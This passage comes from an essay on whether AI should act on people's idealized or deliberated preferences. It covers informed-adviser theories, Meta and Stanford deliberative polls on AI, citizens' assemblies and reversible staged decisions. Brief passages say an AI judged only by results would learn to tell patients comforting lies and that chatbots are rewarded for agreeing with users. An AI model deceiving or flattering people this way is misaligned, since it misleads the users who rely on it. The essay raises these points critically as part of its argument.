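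To compare dying at 85 with dying at 150, the woman's informed self has to know what both lives are like. If Paul is right that some experiences can't be known in advance, the informed self has to live both lives. David Sobel argued in 1994 that this may be impossible. For instance, part of living to 85 may be the sense, at 70, that time is short, and someone who remembers being 140 can't have that sense in the same way. Sobel considered an adviser who lives each life in turn, forgets it before starting the next, and regains all the memories at the end. But remembering a life with a changed outlook is different from living it, and regaining so many memories at once might drive the adviser mad.

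Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that character poses a difficulty as well as memory. Anyone who judges a life has a particular character, and the traits that let them appreciate one life can stop them appreciating another. A restless traveller can't feel why a monk loves his silent routine, and a traveller who acquired the monk's patience might lose the taste for travel. An adviser with no character at all would have no basis for preferring anything. If someone is considering a mind that never feels boredom, their adviser must either be capable of boredom or not, and neither kind of adviser seems neutral.

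The AI could model a parliament of many versions of the woman, each of whom has lived one life, and let them vote and bargain. No single version would have to take in every life, but each would still have to guess about the lives she hasn't lived. Somebody would also have to decide how many seats go to versions who died at 85 and how many to versions who died at 150, which brings back Pettigrew's problem of weights.

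Defenders of extrapolated volition can also reply that Sobel and Rosati attacked definitions of what is good for a person. A definition has to give the right answer in every case, but an AI system needs only a decent estimate, and it can work out that Fred wants box B without living Fred's life. This is a good reply when there is evidence about the options. For a life that nobody has lived, the AI would have to produce the evidence itself, perhaps by simulating the woman at 140. Yudkowsky considers whether a sufficiently detailed simulation might be a person, and admits that ruling out conscious simulations could make the predictions less accurate or bias them. If Paul is right, a simulation that showed what it is like to be 140 might require someone to live through it.

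### Why anyone should listen to their informed self

A perfectly informed adviser could still give advice that the person has no reason to take. Sobel imagines an adviser who has known such perfection that they see ordinary life as we might see life after severe brain damage. This adviser concludes that the actual person would be better off dead. Railton's version helps a little, because his adviser has to consider what the actual person should want in their own circumstances. But it works only if the adviser still cares about that person, and knowing more doesn't guarantee this.

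The philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with intricate machinery for a purpose no human can grasp. In this scenario, Carlsmith could create a world of happy puppies instead. He can't tell whether the other version of himself has seen something precious or gone wrong.

Yudkowsky partly answers this by giving distant wishes less weight. He could accept handing the world over to wishes nobody understands only if there were an understandable reason to do so. But the distance is likely to be greatest for the most unfamiliar outcomes, so an AI that gave distant wishes less weight would help most with mistakes like Fred's and least with someone's decision about whether to alter their mind.

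David Enoch asks why idealized reactions should count for more than actual ones. We trust a watch over a guess because the watch tracks the time, which doesn't depend on either. We could trust an adviser for the same reason if there were independent facts about how good a life is. Many philosophers deny that there are, and hold that what is good depends on how we respond to it. As Enoch observes in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, they rarely count all of our actual responses, so they have to explain why they favour some over others.

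The explanation is easy in Fred's case because he already wants the diamond and better information helps him get it. The same explanation applies to the woman's mistake about nursing homes. But if learning what life is like at 140 would change what she cares about, we can't use her existing aims to show that the change is an improvement. Idealized preferences are therefore a much better guide to how people can get what they want than to what is worth wanting.

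### Different routes to full information

J. David Velleman objected to Brandt that the same facts can move people differently depending on how they learn them. A table of survival rates and a film of someone's hundredth birthday could both inform the woman about old age, and the facts don't make either presentation the correct one.

Carlsmith adds that the order of learning may matter, even if the woman ends up with the same information. If she first hears from lonely hundred-year-olds, she may take the good news about her health to mean more years of loneliness. If she hears the good news first, she may see loneliness as a problem she will have decades to solve. Carlsmith also imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns altruists into egoists. People who have read it think it opened their eyes, while an altruist who hasn't might call it brainwashing. Full information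 apparently includes the novel, but the altruist could reasonably refuse to let their egoist self decide what they really want.

People could choose how an AI should idealize them, but they may choose badly. Some would avoid any fact that threatened their beliefs, and a believer who sees doubt as temptation may not accept that hearing more arguments would improve them. Asking which method they would choose once idealized is circular, and a bad method can pass that test. Brainwashing, for instance, could convince its victims that it was the best way to learn. Carlsmith concludes that people should treat their possible informed selves as advisers and decide for themselves which to follow. This is close to Chang's view that people partly make their reasons by committing themselves.

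A more practical reply is to act only on conclusions that many better-informed versions of a person would share. Carlsmith grants that his informed selves might differ a great deal and still agree that he shouldn't devote his life to eating bricks. An AI could model 1,000 versions of the woman, each of whom learned the facts in a different way or order. If 990 rejected a treatment that caused constant pain, how they learned the facts would hardly matter. If 550 wanted to live to age 150 and 450 didn't, the AI should leave the choice to her.

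This is sensible, but the agreement could be misleading. If one AI system models all 1,000 versions on the false assumption that very old people don't get lonely, every version will share the error. The versions will also tend to agree on what people already understand. Nearly every informed voter would reject a guaranteed income that was about to collapse, but they would probably still disagree on questions like whether a working plan is worth 10 or 50.

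### Alternatives in recent alignment work

An AI that corrects people's mistakes has to distinguish those mistakes from their aims, and it can't do so from behaviour alone. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that even a preference for simpler explanations doesn't solve this problem. A person who always fails to get what they want behaves exactly like someone who wants the opposite and always succeeds, so Fred's choice could also mean that he wanted an empty box.

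Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would not try to fix this by idealizing preferences further. People may have no common scale for values as different as a career and a friendship, and it is unclear which of their preferences an AI should follow when these change or conflict. Expected utility theory also provides no test of which preferences are acceptable. Combining everyone's preferences is harder still, because the calculation is intractable and people can gain by misreporting what they want. Yudkowsky had hoped that one powerful AI could act on humanity's shared wishes, whereas Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want many systems, each with norms for its role. An AI doctor would then have to correct the woman's mistake about nursing homes, as a human doctor should, without any theory of her ideal self. But people have had centuries to work out what they expect of doctors, and they have no such norms for a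 system that runs an economy without workers.

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) add an objection specific to corrected preferences. Somebody has to decide what counts as full information and which conditions distort a choice, and a ranking of options can't settle either. They propose that AI systems represent people's values directly, including the reasons behind them. In one of their examples, an assistant clarifies that a user who asks about health wants vitality and joy, not the longest possible life. An assistant that knew this about the woman of sixty could have seen that her refusal didn't fit what she valued. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are still mostly theoretical.

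Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue in a workshop paper, *Position*, that AI should serve people's aspirations instead of the preferences they reveal. For example, people say they want accurate and honest AI, but they reward chatbots that agree with them. Kazeev and Phan also argue that even coherent preferences can be harmful. In the World Values Survey, fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that accepting a bribe is never justifiable, and an assistant fitted to such attitudes might help people arrange bribes. Kazeev and Phan think the negotiated norms that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour could endorse the same practices.

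Kazeev and Phan propose a fixed floor for AI behavior. An AI should solve the user's problem as competently as it can while staying accurate, honest and lawful, which mainly rules out helping with things like bribery, fraud and fabricated evidence. If it can't help within these limits, it should refuse. Above the floor, it can adapt to people's values, such as how far they put family before independence. Critics could call the floor a Western invention. Kazeev and Phan accept that it comes from a particular tradition, but reply that each part can be judged by something other than popularity, as accuracy can be checked against the facts.

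They object that Yudkowsky's proposal still lets what people would want decide everything. His AI would tell kind lies if improved humanity approved of them. An AI judged only by results would also learn to lie, since exaggerating a treatment's benefits can get patients to stick to it. The floor forbids such lies no matter how good the results are. Like Akhlaghi's right, it would stop an assistant from assuring the woman that she would love being 120, even if her informed self would be grateful for the push.

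The floor helps the woman less with the choice itself. Kazeev and Phan judge competence by outcomes, and the user's goal determines which outcomes matter. That works for a business plan or a course of antibiotics, but the extra 65 years could change the goals she would use to judge those years.

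## The case for asking people after they have deliberated

A government could inform some voters and then ask them what they want, instead of having an AI estimate what better-informed voters would want. The political scientist James Fishkin devised a way to do this in 1988, called the deliberative poll. It surveys a representative sample of people before and after they receive balanced briefings, discuss the issue in small groups and question experts.

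Fishkin thinks ordinary opinion polls mostly record what people say before they have given a subject much thought. One vote almost never decides a referendum, so a busy person has little reason to spend a weekend reading about income guarantees. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, explain that Fishkin wants to know what the public would think if it had a better opportunity to consider an issue. He can't give everyone that opportunity, so he gives it to a sample. He argues that if the sample resembles the public at the start, its conclusions show roughly what the public would have concluded.

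### From the first survey to the second

Suppose the country that is voting on paid work holds a deliberative poll first. It would go roughly like this:

1. A polling firm surveys several thousand people who match the population in age, sex and education, and asks who would like to take part.
2. The organizers invite most of the volunteers to deliberate and put the rest in a control group, which only answers the surveys.
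3. Participants receive briefing materials with arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory committee checks these for balance.
4. Participants meet in groups of about ten. A moderator keeps the discussion civil and encourages quiet members to speak.
5. Each group agrees on questions, and a panel of experts who disagree with one another answers them in front of everyone. Group discussions and panels alternate, usually over a weekend.
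6. Participants and the control group answer the survey again.

The effect of deliberating is the participants' change minus the control group's change. Suppose newspapers report during the study that a pilot scheme has run out of money, and support for the plan falls from 60% to 48% among participants and from 60% to 55% in the control group. Deliberation then accounts for 7 points of the 12-point drop among participants.

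Asking people after they have deliberated, like idealizing their preferences, is meant to show what they would want under better conditions. But here real people do the thinking, so nobody has to model their minds, and anyone who doubts the result can ask them why they changed their answers. Yudkowsky worried that people might find their own improved wishes incomprehensible, but people who change their minds while deliberating can explain why to others.

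The improvement is also much smaller, since nobody is fully informed after a weekend. Revel and Pénigaud point out that the result is still partly hypothetical, because most of the public has not deliberated. If 60% of the country wants to end paid work but only 48% of participants still do on Sunday evening, the lower figure is a prediction about millions of people who may never change their minds.

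### Polls about technology that people hardly knew

In December 2022, Meta and the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs, held a deliberative poll on bullying and harassment in the metaverse, a set of shared virtual-reality spaces. More than 6,300 people from 32 countries took part. According to the lab's *Results of First Global Deliberative Poll*, they considered 56 proposals. Support for giving platform owners access to video from members-only spaces rose from 59% to 71%, and support for requiring creators of spaces with repeated bullying to take a moderation course rose from 67% to 78%. Harsh penalties were less popular, and support for removing such spaces reached only 43%. Participants' scores on nine factual questions rose by about ten percentage points. The lab also surveyed a control group of similar size, but its announcement gives only the participants' changes,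 so some of these increases may have come from the news or from answering the same questions twice.

Meta's next forum, in October 2023, was about how chatbots should treat their users. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) compares 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States with a control group of 1,108. The clearest change was in support for letting a chatbot use someone's past conversations without telling them. On a scale from 0 to 10, this support fell relative to the control group by 1.1 points in Brazil, 0.6 in the United States and 0.5 in both Spain and Germany, though the German result could be chance. Support for using past conversations when people know about it and can delete them rose in all four countries, also relative to the control group. So participants came to care more about whether users know what is happening,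 rather than simply becoming more or less favorable to chatbots.

On most proposals, participants' opinions changed about as much as the control group's. Across 36 proposals in four countries, or 144 cases, there was a statistically significant effect in 30. Chance alone would produce about 7. The Stanford lab considers the unchanged opinions informative too, because people kept them after hearing the arguments on the other side.

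Even the 30 need some caution. Only 39% of the people invited to deliberate took part, while 74% of the control group answered the second survey, so the two groups may have differed at the start. In Germany, they differed on 13 of the 36 proposals. For example, German participants were initially less willing than the control group to let people have romances with chatbots, with a score of 3.8 compared with the control group's 4.8. They then moved up relative to the control group. Five of the eight significant German changes similarly narrowed or reversed an initial gap. A group that starts unusually high or low partly by chance tends to drift back, so deliberation may not explain the whole change.

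Later polls covered AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for their users. Nearly 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey discussed how proactive such agents should be, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025). In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India discussed similar questions. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that they favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial ones, but became more open to those uses if the user had to approve the final step. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that participants wanted agents to ask about their culture instead of guessing it from their location or language. Neither summary gives percentages or results for a control group.

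The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab also ran a poll in October 2025 on proposals from a Colorado law about algorithms that make decisions in areas such as employment, housing and health care. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports that 202 people took part nationally and 52 in Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. A sample of 52 can't show much, because if half of them supported a rule, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points either way. The consequences of such decisions were also fairly familiar, since most adults know what it is like to miss out on a job or a flat.

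Sveinung Arnesen, Fishkin and colleagues ran a similar poll, with a control group, on governments using AI to relocate refugees, run a welfare-to-work programme and decide on parole. Participants became more supportive after learning about the specific uses, according to the *Science and Technology* page of CDDRL, the Stanford centre that houses the lab.

### Who chose the questions

Meta organized several of these polls and had a stake in the answers. It chose the four countries for the 2023 forum, all of which have many Meta users. It also says it chose closed virtual spaces as the subject of the metaverse forum so that the results could guide its own products. Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft joined Meta for the forum on agents, which dealt with questions "the AI industry is considering", according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum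 Invites Public to Weigh In*.

Outsiders checked the materials. For the forum on agents, they included academics and two non-profits, the Collective Intelligence Project and the Center for Democracy and Technology. More than 80% of participants in the metaverse forum thought its issue guide was balanced. But someone who has just learned about an issue from a guide can't easily tell what the guide leaves out.

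The bigger problem is usually which options people are given. The metaverse forum let participants choose how a company should police its virtual spaces, but took for granted that the company would build them. Revel and Pénigaud see the same weakness in citizens' assemblies, whose members deliberate for longer and produce recommendations. They find that assemblies have struggled to redefine the issues they receive and tend to treat them almost like maths problems. A government that wanted to end paid work could likewise hold a balanced weekend of deliberation on three ways of funding the guaranteed income, without asking whether paid work should end.

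The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) lists ten national samples from Meta's forums between 2023 and 2025. In all ten, the share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact on their lives rose after deliberation, by between 1 and 12 percentage points. Participants may have learned things that reassured them, as Arnesen's controlled poll suggests people sometimes do. They may also have been influenced by spending a weekend on an AI-assisted platform reading about what AI can do. In the forum that produced the latest sample, 20% agreed that the platform had sometimes tried to influence their group's opinions.

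Organizers could test how much a briefing influences participants' conclusions by having supporters and critics of a technology write separate briefings, each within agreed standards of accuracy, and giving them to different groups at random. If the groups ended up far apart, much of the difference would be due to the briefings. Participants could also write some of the proposals themselves, which in the referendum would give someone a chance to suggest a four-day week.

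### Pressure within groups and opinions that fade

People who deliberate in a group may change their minds because of a good argument or because the others disagree with them. Revel and Pénigaud raise this worry about citizens' assemblies, which can last up to nine months. Members become attached to one another and start to treat others' good as their own, but some of their agreement may be conformity. Deliberative polls reduce the pressure to conform by not asking groups to agree on an answer and by keeping the final survey confidential.

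Some group pressure may remain. In the 2023 forum, people who already used chatbots and people who didn't moved toward each other. If the users had learned something from experience, we would expect non-users to move toward them, but it is less clear why the users moved too. They may have heard worries that hadn't occurred to them, or group pressure may have pulled everyone toward the middle.

If members of a group come to resemble one another, the poll also contains less information than its size suggests. The effective sample size is roughly

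*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

where *n* is the number of participants, *m* is the size of each group and *ρ* measures how alike its members are. With 400 people in groups of ten and a *ρ* of 0.2, this comes to 400/2.8, or about 143 people. Chang and colleagues relied on t-tests, which normally treat each person's answer as independent, so some of their 30 significant results might not survive a stricter analysis.

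Critics also suspect that people return to their old opinions once they get home, but according to Revel and Pénigaud, Fishkin's team has found that a weekend of deliberation can influence how people vote even a year later. Changing circumstances may be a bigger problem. In the United States, the share of participants who saw AI's impact on their lives as positive rose from 50% to 54% during the 2023 forum. At the 2025 forum, which used a new sample, it rose from 38% to 47%. The starting share had fallen by about 12 points between the forums, more than it rose during either one. Fishkin's lab hopes that these polls can give companies "durable steers", but on a subject that changes this quickly, organizers would probably have to repeat them every year or two.

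### Futures further from daily life

The Stanford lab has asked people directly about a future they hadn't experienced. In November 2025, 319 Americans discussed glasses that use AI to process and record what the wearer sees. They considered three proposals for today, then the same three for a future ten years away in which many people wear such glasses. The table shows the percentage who supported each proposal before and after deliberating.

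| Proposal | Today | In ten years |
|---|---|---|
| The glasses decide by themselves when to record | 18 → 16 | 22 → 16 |
| The glasses decide what to record but ask first | 41 → 46 | 47 → 41 |
| The glasses record only when the wearer tells them to | 73 → 86 | 74 → 83 |

The answers for the two periods barely differ. Perhaps people want control over their own devices whatever else changes, but they may also have pictured the future as the present with more glasses. Some participants reasoned that society had got used to smartphones that record and that the same etiquette would carry over to glasses. That may be right, but similar reasoning would work poorly for a country without paid work, because people have no comparable experience to draw on.

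Citizens' juries, small groups that hear evidence and then give a verdict, have considered a larger change: editing the genes of human embryos. In 2022, 21 people with personal experience of genetic conditions met near Cambridge for four days. Seventeen voted that there were circumstances in which the British government should consider changing the law to allow such editing for serious conditions, and four voted against. No juror could know what it is like to grow up with an edited genome, but they knew a good deal about the illnesses that editing might prevent. In that respect they resembled the patient with severe depression who tries psilocybin, although they were considering a change to someone else's body.

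Japan's Future Design programme, which the economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo helped to found, has some participants speak for future generations. In the town of Yahaba, some residents discussed local policy as if they were living in 2060. Saijo and colleagues also tested the idea in a laboratory game in which groups of three could take more money now or leave more for the groups that played after them. When one member had the job of representing future generations, groups chose the sustainable option 60% of the time, compared with 28% without such a member.

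The method seems to make people care more about their successors' interests. In Pettigrew's terms, it lowers the weight on present selves without improving the estimate of how later selves would score the options. That was enough in the game, because everyone knows later players also like money. But a resident who speaks for the year 2060 still has today's values. If people in 2060 have stopped caring about careers, someone who imagines being one of them may defend careers on their behalf.

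### Whether talk can replace experience

A more basic objection seems to follow from L. A. Paul's argument. Suppose Mary, the scientist in the black-and-white room, spent a weekend with nine other people who had also never seen colour. They could correct one another's mistakes about wavelengths and question a panel of opticians, but none of them would learn what red looks like. Similarly, the hundreds of people in a deliberative poll on an unfamiliar outcome may all lack experience of that outcome.

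Deliberation may also make people more confident than they should be. After the discussion of AI glasses, the share of participants who gave no opinion on whether, in ten years' time, the glasses should decide when to record fell from 11% to 4%. Participants had learned some terms, and the share who could identify an accurate description of frontier AI rose from 51% to 79%. But the share who knew what kind of data language models use rose only from 12% to 13%, and the Stanford lab concluded that deliberation had not necessarily improved participants' understanding of how AI works. The lab added that firsthand experience would help people understand what such devices can do.

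Experience played a part in the earlier forum on chatbots. Among American participants, the share who had used a chatbot rose from 60% before deliberating to 71% afterwards, apparently because the invitation made people curious. They could try one on the Friday and discuss it on the Saturday.

For the referendum, deliberation would still help with everything except the missing experience. In the earlier calculation, which put the chance of collapse at 30%, a yes vote made sense if *v*, the value of life when the plan works, was above about 17. Now suppose the experts persuade participants that the chance is only 10%. With collapse still valued at −40, the expected value becomes

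EV = 0.9*v* + 0.1 × (−40) = 0.9*v* − 4

and a yes vote makes sense if *v* is above about 4.4. The participants know no more about *v* than before, but they no longer need to know it as precisely. Anyone who expects life without paid work to be clearly better than life now, even if not enormously better, can vote yes. If the experts had instead argued that collapse was likely, participants would have needed a much higher *v*, and more of them could reasonably have voted no.

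Group discussion can also fix the failure of imagination that Nomy Arpaly describes, in which people overlook details they could easily have worked out. A retired miner might mention the men who had nobody to talk to after the pit closed, and a mother of four might say that she has never had a day off. The organizers could also invite people from any towns that have tried living without jobs. These accounts would bring participants closer to a sensible guess. They don't answer Paul's objection in the cases where she is right, such as a mind that no longer feels boredom. In those cases, deliberation could make people's answers more confident but worse.

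### A global assembly on the pace of AI

Some public decisions depend less on what the future would feel like. In September 2026, Landemore, a political theorist, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, proposed that a global citizens' assembly decide how fast companies develop the most powerful AI. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had just agreed that development should slow down, but neither company wants to slow down alone, and neither do the American and Chinese governments. American companies and officials also cite competition with China as a reason to avoid binding regulation, which helps sustain the race between companies.

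Landemore and Tang compare both races to Rousseau's stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag, which will feed them all for days, but only if they all stay at their posts. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal. Unlike a player in a prisoner's dilemma, who does better by defecting whatever the others do, a hunter who trusts the others does better by staying. With invented values of 10 for a share of the stag, 4 for a hare, and 0 for waiting for a stag that escapes, staying is worth 10*p*, where *p* is the probability that everyone else stays. Staying therefore beats catching the hare when *p* is above 0.4. With five other hunters who decide independently, each would have to be about 83% likely to stay, because 0.83⁵ is roughly 0.4.

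The players therefore need a way to check on one another and a witness they all trust. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give outside evaluators access. Landemore and Tang doubt that evaluators who work for the labs, and judge them by the labs' own risk thresholds, could reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. They think an assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of labs and governments could do better.

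An assembly of 1,000 people, drawn by lottery from the whole world, would have about 180 Indians, 40 Americans and 7 Kenyans, which is a fairer spread than a council led by the United States and China. But governments might not trust it. Ordinary citizens can't inspect a training run, so they would depend on the evaluators, and somebody would have to choose the experts who brief them. The Chinese government would also have to let its citizens speak freely, and American officials would have to believe that it had.

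Pace is nevertheless a better subject for an assembly than the value of a life without work. Members would mainly have to decide how much risk to accept and whom to trust, and people everywhere have experience of both. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* describes similar tasks, such as setting limits in advance for officials who have to act quickly in an emergency, and reviewing afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. Members would still need some idea of *v*, since a slower pace also delays whatever good AI would bring, but a rough one might be enough. Organizers could also build on existing efforts. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, describe a permanent global assembly that was then being set up, initially to discuss climate change.

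### AI as moderator and summarizer

A global assembly would be slow and expensive, so its supporters increasingly want AI to help. Stanford's online platform already does most of a moderator's job. It manages the queue of speakers, prompts people who haven't spoken and intervenes when someone is rude. This automation let the 2023 forum run 166 small groups.

Other systems also write down what the group thinks. The Stanford Daily's *HAI’s Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC* (2025) describes one in Washington that drafts a consensus statement and the questions for the next round. One of its developers credits it with overwhelmingly positive final petitions. But an AI can write a statement that everyone likes by leaving out their disagreements, and when the outcome is unfamiliar, those disagreements may be the most useful thing a government could learn.

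A month before the proposal with Tang, Landemore published *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, which calls for using AI on a far larger scale. First, chatbots would ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI and what it should never do, and AI models would turn the answers into a draft constitution within months. Next, people from around the world would discuss the draft online, with AI facilitators. Finally, local and national assemblies would lead to a global assembly that could approve, amend or replace the draft. If time ran out before the process was finished, the world would at least have the draft.

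Landemore recognizes that the models could distort the result. An investigation by *The Economist* compared 25 leading models with surveys from 88 countries and found that the models' values were often more extreme than the average person's and less morally diverse than those of people around the world. Several models could draft the text together and record the positions they dropped, but a few companies would still control all of them. Distortion matters more for unfamiliar outcomes than for everyday ones. People will notice a bad summary of their views on bus fares, but if they have only a vague feeling about living to 150, they may accept the model's wording as what they meant all along.

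Many people don't want AI involved in deliberation. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) showed 1,850 Germans descriptions of tasks such as checking facts or summarizing arguments, and randomly varied whether a human or an AI would do each one. People were less willing to join discussions in which AI did these tasks, and expected those discussions to be worse. The effect was strongest among those who saw AI as risky. A poll about the future of AI that relies on AI moderators could therefore lose many of the sceptics whose views it most needs to include, and weighting the sample by age and education wouldn't correct for their absence.

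### Whether the result should bind anyone

If an AI could summarize everyone's considered views, a government might be tempted to follow the summary instead of holding a vote, which Revel and Pénigaud warn against. They welcome AI summaries as a way to show people what they have in common and where they are divided, but object to using them to make binding decisions.

Their first reason is that everyone can see how a vote works. Each person counts once, and everyone knows that the others know this. Nobody can check in the same way whether a language model gave equal attention to every contribution, and people can't give informed consent to rules they don't understand. Their second reason is that a model can't be held accountable for its mistakes as a minister can. They also deny that there is one correct account of what the people want. If a government claimed to have found it, opponents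 would appear to be arguing against their own will.

A yes-or-no vote can't show that someone would accept the end of paid work if nurses could keep nursing. This is a good reason to publish an AI summary of people's views before the vote, but a weaker reason to replace the vote with the summary, because voters who think the summary is wrong need some way to reject it.

Landemore's constitution would not be binding in court. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments often violate but which has gained influence over decades. But she also expects countries that refuse to take part to be left out of joint safety research and preferential deals on chips. This would put considerable pressure behind a document that AI models may have drafted. Weinberg (2026) argues that democratic institutions cannot yet govern deliberation that uses AI.

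Deliberative polls face a milder version of the same problem even when humans do all the deliberating. The participants can't consent for anyone else, so their answers are at most evidence of hypothetical consent, consent that people would give under specified conditions but have not given. One solution is to let a small group deliberate and then let everyone vote. In Ireland, a citizens' assembly recommended liberalizing the abortion law in 2017, and two thirds of voters agreed in a referendum the following year. The voters could learn from the assembly's reasons or ignore them.

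An AI system could treat deliberation the same way when it advises one person. Suppose 300 people in their sixties spent a weekend discussing the life-extending treatment and most decided to accept it. The woman's assistant could tell her this, explain what changed their minds and offer her the same briefing. Neither the assistant nor the group would have the right to accept the treatment for her.

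## The case for small steps that can be undone

Suppose the woman of sixty reads the briefing, learns what changed the others' minds and still can't tell whether she wants to live to 150. If the treatment is a yearly injection, she can have this year's without settling that question, and decide in twelve months whether to have the next one.

In *Opting* (1985), Ullmann-Margalit recommended making life's largest decisions through small steps that can be undone, and she returned to these decisions in *Big Decisions* (2006). She compared decision theory to Newton's physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for very small or very large ones. She defined a big decision as one that changes the chooser's core beliefs and desires and is practically impossible to reverse. The chooser knows this when deciding, and afterwards continues to measure the life they chose against the option they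 rejected. One of her examples is Edward VIII's decision to give up the throne for the woman he loved.

After a big decision, a person judges what follows by a new standard. In a note to the later paper, Ullmann-Margalit mentions a man who hesitated to have children because his friends had all become boring parents. He had a child, became just as boring, and was happy. She asks who could say whether he chose right, and on whose behalf.

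Pettigrew would answer by weighing the earlier man's scores against the later one's. Ullmann-Margalit doubts that such cases have an optimal answer, but thinks people can still act reasonably by splitting the big step into smaller, reversible ones. A woman who is unsure about marrying a man can live with him first. An academic offered a job in a country they have never visited can teach there for a term, then spend a year with their family there.

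She had only personal decisions in mind, and excluded those a statesman makes for a country. *Second-Order Decisions* (Sunstein, 2023), by her co-author on an earlier paper about the strategy, extends it to institutions that lack reliable information and have reason to fear unexpected consequences. Sunstein cites computer experiments in which the psychologist Dietrich Dörner asked people to improve life in some region by, for instance, drilling wells or vaccinating children. Most caused disasters. The few who succeeded took small steps and watched what happened.

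### What a way back is worth

*Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* gives the example of a white cloth, which is easy to dye black but much harder to turn white again. The white cloth therefore has some extra value just because its owner can still choose its color.

In the referendum, suppose that life without paid work will turn out to be worth either 50 or −60, with equal chances, and that life now is worth 0. Abolishing paid work for good has an expected value of 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × (−60) = −5, so the country should keep it. Now suppose it can try the change for a few years, at a cost of 10, and return to the old arrangement for free if the result is bad:

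EV = 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 0 − 10 = 15

The −60 no longer appears in the calculation. If voters can undo the change without loss, they don't need to know how bad the bad outcome would be, beyond what people would suffer during the trial. They still need some idea of how good the good outcome would be, so being able to undo the change solves only half of Paul's problem. They must also be able to tell afterwards which outcome they got, which is harder if the trial has changed what they want.

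Undoing the trial will probably cost something. If it costs *c*, the trial is worth 15 − *c*/2, so it stops being worthwhile when *c* reaches 30 and is no better than the single leap when *c* reaches 40. This cost will probably rise every year as firms close and skills lapse, so a government that wants to benefit from small steps has to spend money to keep it down.

### Ending paid work in stages

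Ordinary consent is given once. Under staged consent, people agree to one stage at a time, and nobody's agreement covers the next stage or anyone else. A programme for the paid-work case might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Stage | Who takes part | How they can leave | When the government stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: two years | 2,000 volunteers | Employers hold their jobs open | More than 20% go back to work early |
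| 2: five years | Five towns that vote to join | The state finds objectors a job elsewhere and pays for the move | Depression rises well above the level in similar towns |
| 3: ten years | One region that votes to join | As before, and colleges keep training nurses and engineers | Refilling essential jobs would take more than five years |
| 4: whole country | Everyone, after a referendum | A second referendum ten years later | The second vote goes against the plan |

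The government should draw the 2,000 by lot from a larger pool of volunteers. The volunteers who are not drawn then form a fair comparison group, though neither group will resemble people who would never volunteer.

The trials also have to measure what people lose besides income. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, points out that work also organizes people's time and gives them identity, company, status, skills and bargaining power. These losses would show up at different stages. The volunteers in the first stage would soon find out whether they could fill their time. Loss of status might appear only when a whole town had stopped working, or might disappear then, since nobody there would have a job. Bargaining power is the hardest to test. While most of the country still works, the government needs workers' labour and taxes, which gives it a reason to treat the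 test towns well. By the fourth stage, it would no longer have that reason.

Stopping rules can also raise false alarms. If each yearly check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one in ten years is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. It would be sensible for an alarm to pause the programme for an investigation instead of ending it.

### Keeping options open while AI advances

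Some writers on AI apply the same idea to civilization as a whole. AI systems would give people the time and safety to work out what they want, without settling the answer for them. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects interviews in which the philosopher William MacAskill defends this approach. He thinks that even if developers had AI systems safely running the economy, it would be reckless to tell the systems to figure out what is right and then do it. He would have them offer arguments, and perhaps new experiences, and let people judge. People might hand over more decisions later, perhaps over a very long time. Under Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition proposal, by contrast, the AI would act on its own estimate of what people would conclude.

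MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord call this period the long reflection. *For A Deep Reflection* quotes a passage from Ord's book *The Precipice* in which the period begins once humanity is safe from catastrophe and has "room to breathe". Estimates of its length range from centuries to millions of years. MacAskill imagines ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, which he considers short. If humanity lasts a billion years, 10,000 years is the same fraction of that time as seven hours is of an eighty-year life.

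MacAskill has since proposed a broader aim in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026). A viatopia is a society that doesn't know its destination but is well placed to reach a good one, much as lost hikers climb to higher ground before choosing a route. He also criticizes solving the most urgent problems one at a time, because many huge problems would come at once during the arrival of superintelligence, and a society without a sense of direction might pursue short-term gains that harm its long-term future. This is a fair criticism of small steps, since two equally small steps can lead to very different outcomes. For example, a guaranteed income from a fund that citizens own leaves them with more choices later than one that depends on a single company's goodwill.

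*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a 2026 survey, groups such proposals as "waypoint futures" and lists their assumptions. The benefits of learning more before committing must outweigh the harm from delay, and the institutions that keep options open must not become permanent themselves. The survey also criticizes positive visions in general for skipping the transition, when AI is advancing quickly and the institutions have not yet been built. Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA also quotes, argues that open options help only if careful people inherit them. In his view, the danger lies in futures where wise people who are willing to change course never get control, because if they do, most of the worst outcomes have already been avoided.

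### Drifting into a life no one chose

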